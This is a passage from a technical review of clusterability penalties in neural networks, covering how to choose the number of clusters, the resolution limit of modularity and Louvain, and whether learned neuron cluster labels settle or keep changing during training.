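The corrected separation $C$ falls slowly as $k$ grows, even though individual cross-cluster weights get smaller relative to those inside clusters. It falls because cross-cluster weights make up more of the matrix, seven eighths at $k = 8$ compared with half at $k = 2$. Their share of the squared weight rises from 1.7% at $k = 2$ to 5.4% at $k = 8$. For someone who wants to study one cluster and ignore the others, this total matters more than the size of a typical weight, so the corrected $C$ is the better measure.

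The table doesn't give the task loss, which is a serious gap because using eight clusters might raise the loss much more than using two, and the sweep wouldn't show it.

Golechha and colleagues report no repeated runs for the sweep, so small differences, such as the one between $k = 4$ and $k = 5$, mean little. The fixed training time could also explain part of the downward trend. At $k = 8$, $C$ started at 0.12 and may not have leveled off within two epochs.

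It's also unclear which labels the sweep used. The method section describes consecutive blocks of equal size, and the starting values for $k = 4$, 6 and 8 are just below chance, as expected for such blocks. But 0.601 at $k = 2$ is surprisingly high for arbitrary blocks. The main text also describes these results as similar to those from its spectral clustering of a CIFAR-10 network, which suggests spectral labels. If the labels were spectral, the near-chance values at larger $k$ could come from arbitrary pairing of input and output clusters, since the published algorithm has no step to match them. Spectral clusters can also be unequal in size, which would raise the chance level above $1/k$ and make the corrected values in the table too high.

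The baseline has the same problem. Spectral clustering gave a $C$ of about 0.6 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at $k = 2$, which is only 0.2 after correction. $C$ fell further as $k$ rose and remained not far above $1/k$. Even 0.2 may be too high, because random weights would give $C = 0.72^2 + 0.28^2 = 0.60$ if the algorithm had put 72% of the neurons on each side in one cluster.

Golechha and colleagues used $k = 4$ for the rest of their experiments and say they chose it arbitrarily. They recommend choosing $k$ to suit the task, possibly by sweeping over several values. Their results on circuit size and specialisation therefore apply to four clusters and might differ for two or sixteen.

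### Dividing ordinary networks into 2 to 12 clusters

Filan and colleagues instead trained networks without any clusterability penalty and changed only $k$, the number of clusters that spectral clustering had to find, so their results concern the measurement of clusters, not their formation. They trained ten pruned multilayer perceptrons per condition, with and without dropout, and compared each with 320 shuffled copies of itself. Their main experiments used $k = 12$, with five networks per condition and 50 shuffled copies of each.

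N-cut rises with $k$ because it adds up one term per cluster, so the table gives n-cut divided by $k$, the probability that a randomly drawn link leaves its cluster. These are the values for MNIST:

| $k$ | Evenly spread links | No dropout | Shuffled copies | Beat every copy | Dropout | Shuffled copies | Beat every copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0 of 10 | 0.166 | 0.162 | 0 of 10 |
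| 4 | 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.511 | 7 of 10 | 0.460 | 0.510 | 10 of 10 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.651 | 0.673 | 10 of 10 | 0.603 | 0.673 | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.714 | 0.740 | 10 of 10 | 0.669 | 0.742 | 10 of 10 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.740 | 0.765 | 5 of 5 | 0.696 | 0.771 | 5 of 5 |

With anywhere from 4 to 12 clusters, most networks were easier to divide than all their shuffled copies, and dropout widened the gap. This was also true on Fashion-MNIST. With two clusters, none of the 40 networks across the two datasets was easier to divide than all its copies. Filan and colleagues conjecture that their findings hold for any $k$ that is neither too small nor close to the number of neurons, but they don't explain why $k = 2$ is different.

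The shape of the network suggests an explanation. It has 784 pixels, four hidden layers of 256 neurons and 10 outputs. Suppose spectral clustering put the pixels and the first hidden layer in one cluster and everything else in the other. The only links between the clusters would then be those between the first and second hidden layers. If the links that survived pruning were equally dense and equally strong everywhere, the n-cut would be

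$$\frac{65{,}536}{466{,}944} + \frac{65{,}536}{332{,}800} = 0.34$$

The measured value was 0.333. This kind of division separates early layers from late ones, whereas a clusterability penalty is meant to produce clusters that run side by side through the layers. Shuffling the entries within each matrix barely affects a division by depth, so the trained networks would have no advantage over their shuffled copies. Divisions by depth may also lower n-cut for larger $k$, but they lower it for the shuffled copies too, so comparing the trained networks with their copies is more informative than n-cut alone.

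### What $k$ means when labels can change

A method with soft memberships needs one column of probabilities per group, so the user sets $k$ in advance. But a group can lose all its neurons during training, so without a balance term $k$ is only an upper limit on the number of groups. A strong balance term, like the one in SplitNet, keeps all $k$ groups filled.

Neither $C$ nor n-cut can be used to choose a sensible number of clusters below that limit. Merging two clusters turns the weights between them into inside weights, so $C$ stays the same or rises. Merging also never raises n-cut, because the share of links leaving the merged cluster is at most the larger of the two original clusters' shares. Both measures are at their best with a single cluster, so something else has to favor having more clusters.

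In Zhang and colleagues' method, a budget for connections pushes the number of groups up, while the task loss pushes it down because fewer groups leave more connections in place. Each layer ends up with its own number of groups. The binary gates allow only powers of two, so a layer that would work best with three groups has to use two or four.

In the eigenvalue penalty, $k$ is the number of smallest eigenvalues in the sum. Filan and colleagues penalised the second, third and fourth, which corresponds to four clusters. A penalty on the second eigenvalue alone would correspond to two clusters. The depth division above suggests that this penalty could fall just because the links between two neighbouring layers became weak, although the rescaling step that Filan and colleagues apply after each update limits this.

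With other methods, the number of clusters is an outcome of training. Qian and colleagues trained networks with noisy neurons, and the strength of the noise affected how clearly the four groups appeared. Stronger noise widened the gap between the fourth and fifth eigenvalues, a sign of four separate groups, but also raised the test error, so they picked a strength that roughly balanced the two. The user of such a method doesn't set $k$, but does set a parameter, such as noise strength, that affects whether any clusters are visible.

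With distance penalties, too, the number of modules depends on the penalty's strength. Soligo and colleagues found that as the penalty grew, modules first became independent in the later layers of their policies, while still sharing features in the first layer. In two of their three tasks, the modules separated completely under stronger penalties. Raising the penalty far beyond that point eventually made both sparsity and performance collapse. They counted the modules with a community-detection algorithm, which also affects the count.

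### Louvain and the resolution limit

The Louvain algorithm looks for the division of a graph with the highest modularity, Newman's score from which Golechha and colleagues derived $C$. For a graph with $L$ links, modularity is

$$Q = \sum_s \left[ \frac{l_s}{L} - \left( \frac{d_s}{2L} \right)^2 \right]$$

where $l_s$ is the number of links inside community $s$ and $d_s$ is the sum of its points' degrees. The second term is the share of links that one would expect inside the community by chance. Putting everything in one community gives $Q = 0$, so the score can favour an intermediate number of communities, unlike $C$.

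Louvain does not require the user to choose $k$. It starts with every point in its own community and moves points to neighbouring communities as long as this raises $Q$. It then treats each community as a single point and repeats the process until no move or merger raises $Q$.

Louvain tends to find too many modules in layered networks. The chance term in modularity assumes that any two neurons could be linked, but in a multilayer perceptron only neurons in neighbouring layers are. A module that runs from the inputs to the outputs therefore has fewer internal links than a community needs to score well, and Louvain often cuts it into pieces along its depth. Louvain may also group inputs that feed many neurons with everything they feed.

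Soligo and colleagues changed the procedure by leaving the inputs out at first, then assigning each one to the community it was most strongly connected to. They also merged neighbouring modules as long as the sum of isolation and correlation alignment rose. Merging alone raised isolation by 16.8% and alignment by 33.7%, compared with standard Louvain. Since mergers tend to raise isolation, they define the isolation of a single-module network as 0 to keep the whole network from merging into one module. But this also means that the last two modules will almost never merge, even when a single module is the right answer, as it seemed to be for their Pong policy.

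In large graphs, modularity can have the opposite fault and find too few communities. *Resolution limit in community detection* (Fortunato and Barthélemy, 2007) illustrates this with a ring of 30 groups. Each group has five points, all linked to one another, and a single link joins each group to the next. There are 10 links inside each group, so the total number of links is $L = 30 \times 10 + 30 = 330$. The 30 groups are obvious in a drawing, but treating them as separate communities gives $Q = 0.876$, while merging neighbouring groups into 15 pairs gives a higher value, $Q = 0.888$.

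Merging two neighbours brings one more link inside, which adds $1/330 = 0.0030$ to $Q$, but it also raises the number of inside links expected by chance, which subtracts $2 \times (22/660)^2 = 0.0022$. The gain is larger, so merging raises $Q$. If the ring had only 20 groups, the gain would be $1/220 = 0.0045$ and the loss $2 \times (22/440)^2 = 0.0050$, and the groups would stay separate. Only the size of the rest of the graph differs between the two cases. Fortunato and Barthélemy show that two communities can merge even when only a single link joins them, if each has fewer than about $\sqrt{L/2}$ inside links. Communities joined by more links can merge at much larger sizes.

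The same calculation shows that in a weight graph with $k$ clusters of equal total strength, merging two clusters raises $Q$ if the links between them carry more than $2/k^2$ of the graph's total link strength, the share expected if links were spread evenly. This threshold is 12.5% for four clusters, 3.1% for eight and 0.2% for thirty. Modularity is therefore unlikely to merge well-separated clusters in the small policies of Soligo and colleagues, which have two or three modules. In a large network with dozens of modules, a few leftover weights could be enough to merge two of them. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) notes that in graphs built from experiments, a few false links can likewise make modularity merge unrelated groups.

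The effect also occurs in real networks. Fortunato and Barthélemy maximised modularity on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, with 306 neurons and 2,345 connections, and found four modules. When they ran the search again inside each module, they found 15 submodules in total, all of which met modularity's criterion for a module.

Other scores avoid this limit, at least by some definitions. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) reports a proof that the Constant Potts Model is free of it in the sense that the best division of the whole graph is still the best for any subset of its communities. But this definition is weak, because a method that returns each connected piece of a graph also satisfies it, and that method would treat the whole ring as one community.

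*Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (2015) suggests that maximizing modularity on a weighted graph could produce any desired number of communities if the links are weighted suitably. A clusterability penalty also changes the weights, and Louvain becomes less likely to merge clusters as the penalty weakens the links between them.

### Rules for choosing $k$

The simplest way to choose the number of clusters is to count the independent parts of the task. This requires knowing the parts and assuming that every layer has the same number of them. That assumption was false even for the synthetic tasks in which Qian and colleagues mixed two of the inputs or outputs. No such count is available for photographs or text.

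A second option is the eigengap rule, which takes $k$ from the largest jump in the sorted eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian. In the 4-by-4 example from the first section, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.20, 0.72, 0.91, 1.09, 1.28, 1.80 and 2. The jump from 0.20 to 0.72 comes after the second eigenvalue, so $k = 2$. The jump from 1.28 to 1.80 is equally large, but it only mirrors the first, because the eigenvalues of a layered network's weight graph are symmetric around 1. The rule therefore needs only the eigenvalues below 1.

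von Luxburg finds that the rule works well when clusters are pronounced and gives ambiguous answers when they overlap. This is a problem for clusterability penalties. Before training with the penalty, a network may have no clear clusters to count. Afterwards, the rule will probably return whatever $k$ the penalty used, since the penalty created the clusters. It is more useful for methods that let the number emerge, such as Qian and colleagues' regularizer.

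Automatic versions of the rule often need the user to set an upper limit on $k$. According to *Approximate spectral clustering with eigenvector selection and self-tuned k* (2023), a range of earlier methods for finding $k$ require a maximum that is safely larger than the true number. Von Luxburg lists another general approach, which is to look for the $k$ that gives the most stable clusters. This assumes that the right number gives similar clusters when the data change slightly.

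Hierarchical clustering avoids choosing a single number of clusters. Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, argues that nobody knows the right resolution in advance. The method describes each hidden neuron by its correlations with the inputs and outputs, then builds a tree by merging small clusters into larger ones. A reader can cut the tree at any level. This works for analysing a trained network, but a penalty with fixed blocks needs a value of $k$ before training starts.

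For such a penalty, the sweep that Golechha and colleagues recommend is the most practical choice, provided one also records what their own sweep left out. One would train at $k = 2$, 4, 8 and so on, with several random seeds and penalty strengths, and compare the task loss at equal corrected $C$. Doubling $k$ makes the blocks nest, so a clear drop in loss at a larger $k$ would suggest noise or poor optimisation rather than a better division. One would then choose the largest $k$ with an acceptable loss. This rule assumes that smaller clusters are more useful, which is plausible for someone studying each cluster by hand, but only if the clusters do different things.

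Comparisons of $C$ or n-cut are more reliable when both sides have the same $k$. Fortunato and Barthélemy likewise suggest using modularity and similar scores only to compare divisions with equal numbers of modules.

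## Whether learned assignments settle or keep changing

Learned labels are useful for studying a finished network only if they stop changing. If a tenth of the neurons still changed cluster every epoch at the end of training, the final clusters would partly depend on when training stopped.

### Measuring how much labels change

The reassignment rate is the share of neurons whose label differs between two checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training. Cluster names are arbitrary, so one has to match them first. K-means numbers its clusters in no particular order, and cluster 1 at one checkpoint may be cluster 2 at the next even if no neuron has moved. If neuron $i$ has the label $z_i$ at the first checkpoint and $z'_i$ at the second, the rate for $n$ neurons is

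$$r = 1 - \frac{1}{n} \max_{\pi} \sum_i \mathbb{1}[\pi(z'_i) = z_i]$$

where $\pi$ runs over all ways of renaming the clusters. Four clusters have only 24 renamings, so a computer can try them all. For larger numbers, the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one pairing, does the job quickly. The same renaming has to apply to the input and output neurons of a weight matrix. Renaming the two sides separately would hide a real change in which input cluster feeds which output cluster.

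Suppose a clustering puts neurons 1–4 in cluster A and 5–8 in cluster B, and a later one puts 1–3 in B and 4–8 in A. Seven of the eight labels differ. If we swap the names in the later clustering, only neuron 4 has moved, so $r$ is 12.5%. Methods that store memberships throughout training, such as SplitNet, keep the same names, so they don't need this step.

Two other scores don't need matching either. One is the adjusted Rand index, which Soligo and colleagues used to compare groupings. The other, normalized mutual information (NMI), measures how much one labeling reveals about the other:

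$$\text{NMI}(A, B) = \frac{I(A; B)}{\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}}$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information and $H$ the entropy, which measures how evenly a labeling spreads neurons over clusters. NMI is 1 for labelings that are identical apart from the cluster names. In the example, NMI is 0.56, although only one neuron moved. Unrelated labelings of a small layer score slightly above zero by chance, about 0.05 for 64 neurons in four clusters. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this chance agreement.

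Comparing only neighbouring checkpoints can hide slow drift. If 2% of neurons switch to a random other cluster between each checkpoint and the next, every comparison looks stable, but with four clusters, about 56% of neurons would have a different label after 50 checkpoints. Comparing each checkpoint with the final labels as well helps reveal this drift.

### Why alternating updates should settle

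Suppose a method updates weights and labels in turn, and both updates lower the same objective, $F(W, z) = L_{\text{task}}(W) + \lambda R(W, z)$. The weight step lowers $F$ for the current labels, and the label step then picks labels with a lower penalty for the current weights, or keeps the old ones if it finds none. $F$ never rises, and it falls whenever the labels change, so training can't return to an earlier combination of weights and labels.

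This doesn't quite prove that the labels stop changing, since an old labeling could return with different weights. Finding the best weights for each labeling before updating the labels would guarantee that they stop. Each labeling would then have one value of $F$ and could occur only once, and the number of labelings is finite. Real training takes only some gradient steps between label updates, but the labels will still stop changing if new ones are accepted only when they lower $F$ by at least a fixed amount $\delta$. If $F$ starts at 3 and can't go below 0, a $\delta$ of 0.01 allows at most 300 label changes.

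Actual training breaks the assumptions. Weight steps use small batches of examples, so a step that lowers the task loss on one batch can raise it on the full dataset. The penalty depends only on the weights, so this noise affects it only through them. Lowering the learning rate reduces the problem.

The label step can also break the argument that $F$ never rises, because spectral clustering looks for a low n-cut while the penalty on the weights may be $1 - C$. In the 4-by-4 example from the first section, an algorithm that minimises n-cut would move from the labels that isolate output neuron 3 to the labels {1,3} and {2,4}. The new labels are better for most purposes, but they lower $C$ from 0.97 to 0.94, which at $\lambda = 40$ would raise the training loss by about 1.2. Spectral clustering also minimises n-cut only approximately.

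Even when the argument holds, it guarantees only that changes stop, not that they stop at good labels.

### How a strong penalty locks in early labels

Suppose there are two clusters and only one neuron's label can change. Let $a$ be the neuron's total squared weight to its own cluster, and let the vector $b$ hold its weights to the other cluster. The penalty on the neuron's weights is $\lambda|b|^2$. A label update puts the neuron in the cluster to which it has more squared weight, so it switches if $|b|^2 > a$.

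Suppose first that the task loss doesn't affect $b$. The gradient of the penalty is $2\lambda b$, so small steps of gradient descent follow

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -2\lambda b, \qquad b(t) = b(0)\,e^{-2\lambda t}$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. Since $|b|^2$ starts below $a$ and can only shrink, the neuron never switches. Its first label is also its last, even if that label came from an accident of the starting weights.

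Now let the task loss push $b$ in a fixed direction with a gradient of constant length $G$. The push and the penalty balance when $b$ has length $G/(2\lambda)$. On the way there, $b$ is never longer than the larger of its starting and final lengths. The neuron therefore switches only if

$$G > 2\lambda\sqrt{a}$$

With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the threshold is $G = 1$. At $G = 0.8$, $b$ settles at length 0.8 and the neuron stays in its cluster. At $G = 1.2$, $b$ would settle at length 1.2. If it starts at zero, it passes length 1 at $t = 1.8$, which is about 18 steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

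Noise in the gradient makes the boundary less sharp. The next table keeps $a = 1$ and $G = 0.8$ and assumes a single weight to the other cluster, a learning rate of 0.1 and gradient noise with a standard deviation of 1 per step. The last two columns show where the weight would settle if the labels stayed fixed, and how widely it would fluctuate around that value.

| $\lambda$ | Threshold for $G$ | Weight settles at | Standard deviation |
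|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.13 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$ the neuron switches. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it's close to the boundary, and a label update at a random moment would switch it about one time in five. At $\lambda = 2$ it almost never switches, because the weight would have to be more than six standard deviations above its average. So a strong penalty keeps early labels fixed, while a weak one lets neurons near the boundary switch.

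Once a neuron has switched, the penalty stops shrinking $b$ and starts shrinking the neuron's old connections. Moving it back would require a task gradient above $2\lambda|b|$ on the old connections, and $|b|$ is now at least $\sqrt a$ and can grow without penalty. Repeated switching therefore requires noise or a task gradient that changes direction. In practice the gradient changes, since a useful connection reduces the error that made it useful, so the threshold is only a rough guide.

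The calculation also applies roughly to the loss of Golechha and colleagues, where the pull on a cross-cluster weight is $2\lambda C W/S$, so $\lambda C/S$ replaces $\lambda$. A 64-by-64 layer with PyTorch's default starting weights has a total squared weight $S$ of about 21. With $\lambda = 40$ and four clusters, the effective strength is about 0.5 at the start and 1.9 when $C$ approaches 1, if $S$ stays the same. The threshold for switching would rise fourfold during training, and further if $a$ grows. If someone added label updates to this loss, most label changes would probably happen early.

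A penalty on the length of $b$ instead of its square, as in SplitNet, pulls $b$ toward zero with the same force $\lambda$ however long $b$ is. If $G$ is below $\lambda$, $b$ shrinks to zero, and if it is above, $b$ keeps growing until the neuron switches. This threshold doesn't depend on $a$, so the same pull is enough to move a neuron whether its ties to its cluster are strong or weak, though a strongly tied neuron takes longer to leave.

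Softmax also helps lock in soft memberships, including SplitNet's, because it slows their change as they approach 0 or 1. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) derives this for a router, the part of a mixture of experts that picks which group of neurons (expert) processes an input. If $p$ is the vector of the router's probabilities of picking each expert, gradient descent changes it at a rate proportional to the square of the matrix $\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. This matrix is zero if one probability is 1 and the rest are 0, so gradient descent can't change those probabilities, whatever the loss. With two experts, the rate is proportional to $(p_1 p_2)^2$, which is about 640 times lower at probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 than at 0.5 and 0.5.

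### Evidence from weights, images and routers

None of the studies of clusterability penalties discussed so far reports a reassignment rate. Some had no reassignments to report. For example, the 2024 experiments of Golechha and colleagues kept one set of spectral labels throughout. Running spectral clustering again at the end of training could have shown whether it would still pick the same clusters. With $C$ at 0.99 it almost certainly would, but only because the penalty had by then shaped the weights to fit the labels.

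*On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* (2021) finds communities of neurons at successive training iterations, using graphs of activations instead of weights, and tests whether modularity rises with accuracy. It also lists how many neurons each community contains at the first and twentieth iterations, but you can't tell from the sizes whether the same neurons stayed together.

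The closest evidence on neuron labels comes from research on making networks sparse. Tyagi, Young and colleagues (2025), in *SHUFFLESPARSE*, trained networks whose weight matrices could have nonzero entries only in a regular pattern, such as blocks or diagonals. They let training choose the order of each layer's input neurons. For a block pattern, choosing the order amounts to choosing which neurons belong to which block. The order starts as a soft matrix $M$ whose rows and columns each add up to 1, and the loss includes

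$$P(M) = \sum_i \big(\|M_{i:}\|_1 - \|M_{i:}\|_2\big) + \sum_j \big(\|M_{:j}\|_1 - \|M_{:j}\|_2\big)$$

The difference between the sum of a row's entries and the row's Euclidean length is zero only if the row has a single nonzero entry, so $P$ pushes $M$ toward a definite order. Once $P$ falls below a threshold in a layer, the method picks the closest definite order and freezes it.

In an image classifier with a diagonal pattern and 90% of the weights in the sparse layers removed, $P$ fell steeply and then levelled off in every layer. Earlier layers took longer, and layers froze at widely different epochs. The orders settled because the growing penalty forced them to. $P$ measures how definite an order is, so it doesn't show how many neurons changed places. Learning the order helped slightly. At 95% sparsity, the network scored 69.5% on ImageNet with either the default order or a fixed random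 one, and 70.1% with a learned order. The random order made no difference, as the symmetry argument predicts for training from scratch.

*Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) reports direct measurements of label changes, though for images rather than neurons. Its method, DeepCluster, trains an image network without human labels. Each epoch, it runs k-means on the network's features for 1.3 million images, then trains the network to predict each image's cluster. The normalized mutual information (NMI) between the clusters of successive epochs rose during training but levelled off below 0.8, so many images kept changing clusters. Caron and colleagues report that this did not harm training.

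How much change an NMI of 0.8 implies depends on the number of clusters. If the clusters are of equal size, Fano's inequality shows that at least about 15% of items must have moved with 10,000 clusters, the number that worked best for DeepCluster, but only about 6% with four. An NMI of 0.8 would therefore be less worrying for a network split into four clusters. The large number of clusters may also explain why DeepCluster never settled. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so with 10,000 clusters DeepCluster has to divide a typical class into about ten parts, which it can do in many nearly equivalent ways. In *DC3DCD* (2023), which applies the same idea to finding changes between 3D scans, the labels changed a lot in the first epochs but soon reached an NMI above 0.8.

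Routers in mixtures of experts offer another comparison. Each expert keeps its identity throughout training, so assignments can be compared across checkpoints without matching labels. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) recorded the top expert for each of 16,384 tokens (words or word fragments) at checkpoints 200 steps apart in language models with 64 experts. At the first checkpoint, agreement with the starting model was about 2%, as expected by chance. By 10% of the way through training, 60% of tokens kept their expert from one checkpoint to the next, and by the end more than 95% did. Routing can be less stable in image models. In *Teacher-Guided Routing for Sparse Vision Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), agreement in an ordinary model often dropped to between 50% and 60% early in training.

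A router changes by small gradient steps, while DeepCluster solves a new clustering problem every epoch. Clusterability penalties that adjust memberships gradually, such as SplitNet's, probably behave more like routers. Rerunning spectral clustering during training would be more like DeepCluster, though with far fewer clusters. These are guesses by analogy, since tokens and images are not neurons and a router's choices don't change the tokens.

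### Changes that come from the measurement

K-means starts from randomly chosen centres, so rerunning it on the same weights can give different labels. Spectral partitions of large ImageNet networks have varied between k-means starts for this reason. Clustering the same checkpoint several times and computing the reassignment rate between those runs shows how much reassignment the algorithm causes by itself. If the rate is 10% between runs on the same weights and 12% between checkpoints, most of the apparent change comes from the algorithm.

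Cluster assignments also depend on the similarity measure. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, grouped the hidden neurons of 249 small MNIST classifiers using eight similarity measures. Four were upstream measures, which compare how neurons respond to inputs, for example through the covariance of their activations, and four were downstream measures, which compare how neurons affect the network's output or loss. Upstream measures mostly agreed with each other on which neurons belonged together, as did downstream measures, but the two kinds agreed little with each other.

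Each of these comparisons was within a single layer of a single network, so training couldn't have caused the disagreement. Someone who labels neurons by activations at one checkpoint and by gradients at the next would see many neurons reassigned even if the network hadn't changed. Stable labels under one measure also don't prove that a network has only one settled grouping, since another measure can give a quite different one. Lange and colleagues didn't test groupings based on weights, the kind a clusterability penalty would use.

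They expect that if someone trained a network to have clearer clusters, activations and cluster labels would reinforce each other and entrench accidental clusters from the start of training, much as the threshold calculation suggests for weights. They propose soft assignments as a remedy but have not tried them.

### Keeping labels flexible early and stable later

*Deep Modularity Networks with Diversity-Preserving Regularization* warns that soft assignments can harden too soon in graph clustering. It adds a term that pushes each point's membership probabilities toward a single cluster, but gives the term a weight of only 0.001 to 0.1 so that the probabilities sharpen slowly. Used alone, the term raised the NMI with the true categories from 69.3% to 71.6% on one co-author network, lowered it from 53.5% to 52.8% on another, and changed it little on the three citation networks. The paper doesn't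 measure how fast the memberships hardened, so it doesn't show that a larger weight would harden them too soon.

A warm-up phase without the penalty addresses lock-in more directly. With $\lambda = 0$ the threshold for switching is zero, so the task alone shapes the weights from which an algorithm then computes the first labels. Golechha and colleagues found that the length of the warm-up made no difference, but this has little bearing on learned labels because they used arbitrary blocks chosen without regard to the weights. After a long warm-up, the penalty must also remove cross-cluster connections that the network has learned to use.

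Raising the penalty gradually, often called annealing, makes the transition less abrupt. In the calculation above, a neuron with $a = 1$ and $G = 0.8$ can switch as long as $\lambda$ is below 0.4. Neurons that the task pulls only weakly toward another cluster lock in first, while those pulled more strongly have longer to move. Tyagi and colleagues raise the weight of $P$ gradually from zero, and they got similar results over a tenfold range of its final value.

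Updating labels less often also reduces the number of changes, but it can entrench the current labels without improving them. Between updates, cross-cluster weights that the task doesn't support shrink by a factor of $e$ every $1/(2\lambda\eta)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and plain gradient descent, that is 10 steps at $\eta = 0.1$ and 1,000 steps at $\eta = 0.001$. Brain-inspired modular training performs its swaps every 200 steps. After that many steps, almost none of such a weight would remain in the first case, and 82% would remain in the second. The effect of a given interval therefore depends on the penalty strength and the learning rate. Caron and colleagues found that updating once per epoch was nearly optimal for DeepCluster, although clustering took a third of the total time.

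The most drastic remedy is to freeze the labels. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) did this for routers in *StableMoE* to prevent what they call routing fluctuation, in which the same input goes to different experts during training. The input then updates all of those experts, but the finished model uses only one of them for it. Their method first learns a balanced assignment of tokens to experts, copies it into a small separate router, and then freezes that router for the rest of training. A neuron that changes clusters wastes training in a similar way, because the penalty removes the connections it had built up. SplitNet also ends all label changes when it switches to hard groups.

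*Improving Routing in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Graph of Tokens* (2025) describes an even simpler approach from earlier work, a random router that is never trained. Like arbitrary blocks, this router is stable from the first step but does not adapt to what the network learns.

It would be reasonable to freeze the assignments once the reassignment rate is no higher than the rate between repeated clusterings of the same weights. Freezing each layer separately also seems better than freezing the whole network at once, since the layers in Tyagi and colleagues' work settled at very different times. A low reassignment rate does not show that the labels are good, because a strong penalty produces a low rate whether or not they are. To check for lock-in, one could train copies of a network from the same starting weights with different initial labels. If each copy ends close to the labels it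 started with, the labels have settled only because the penalty held them in place.
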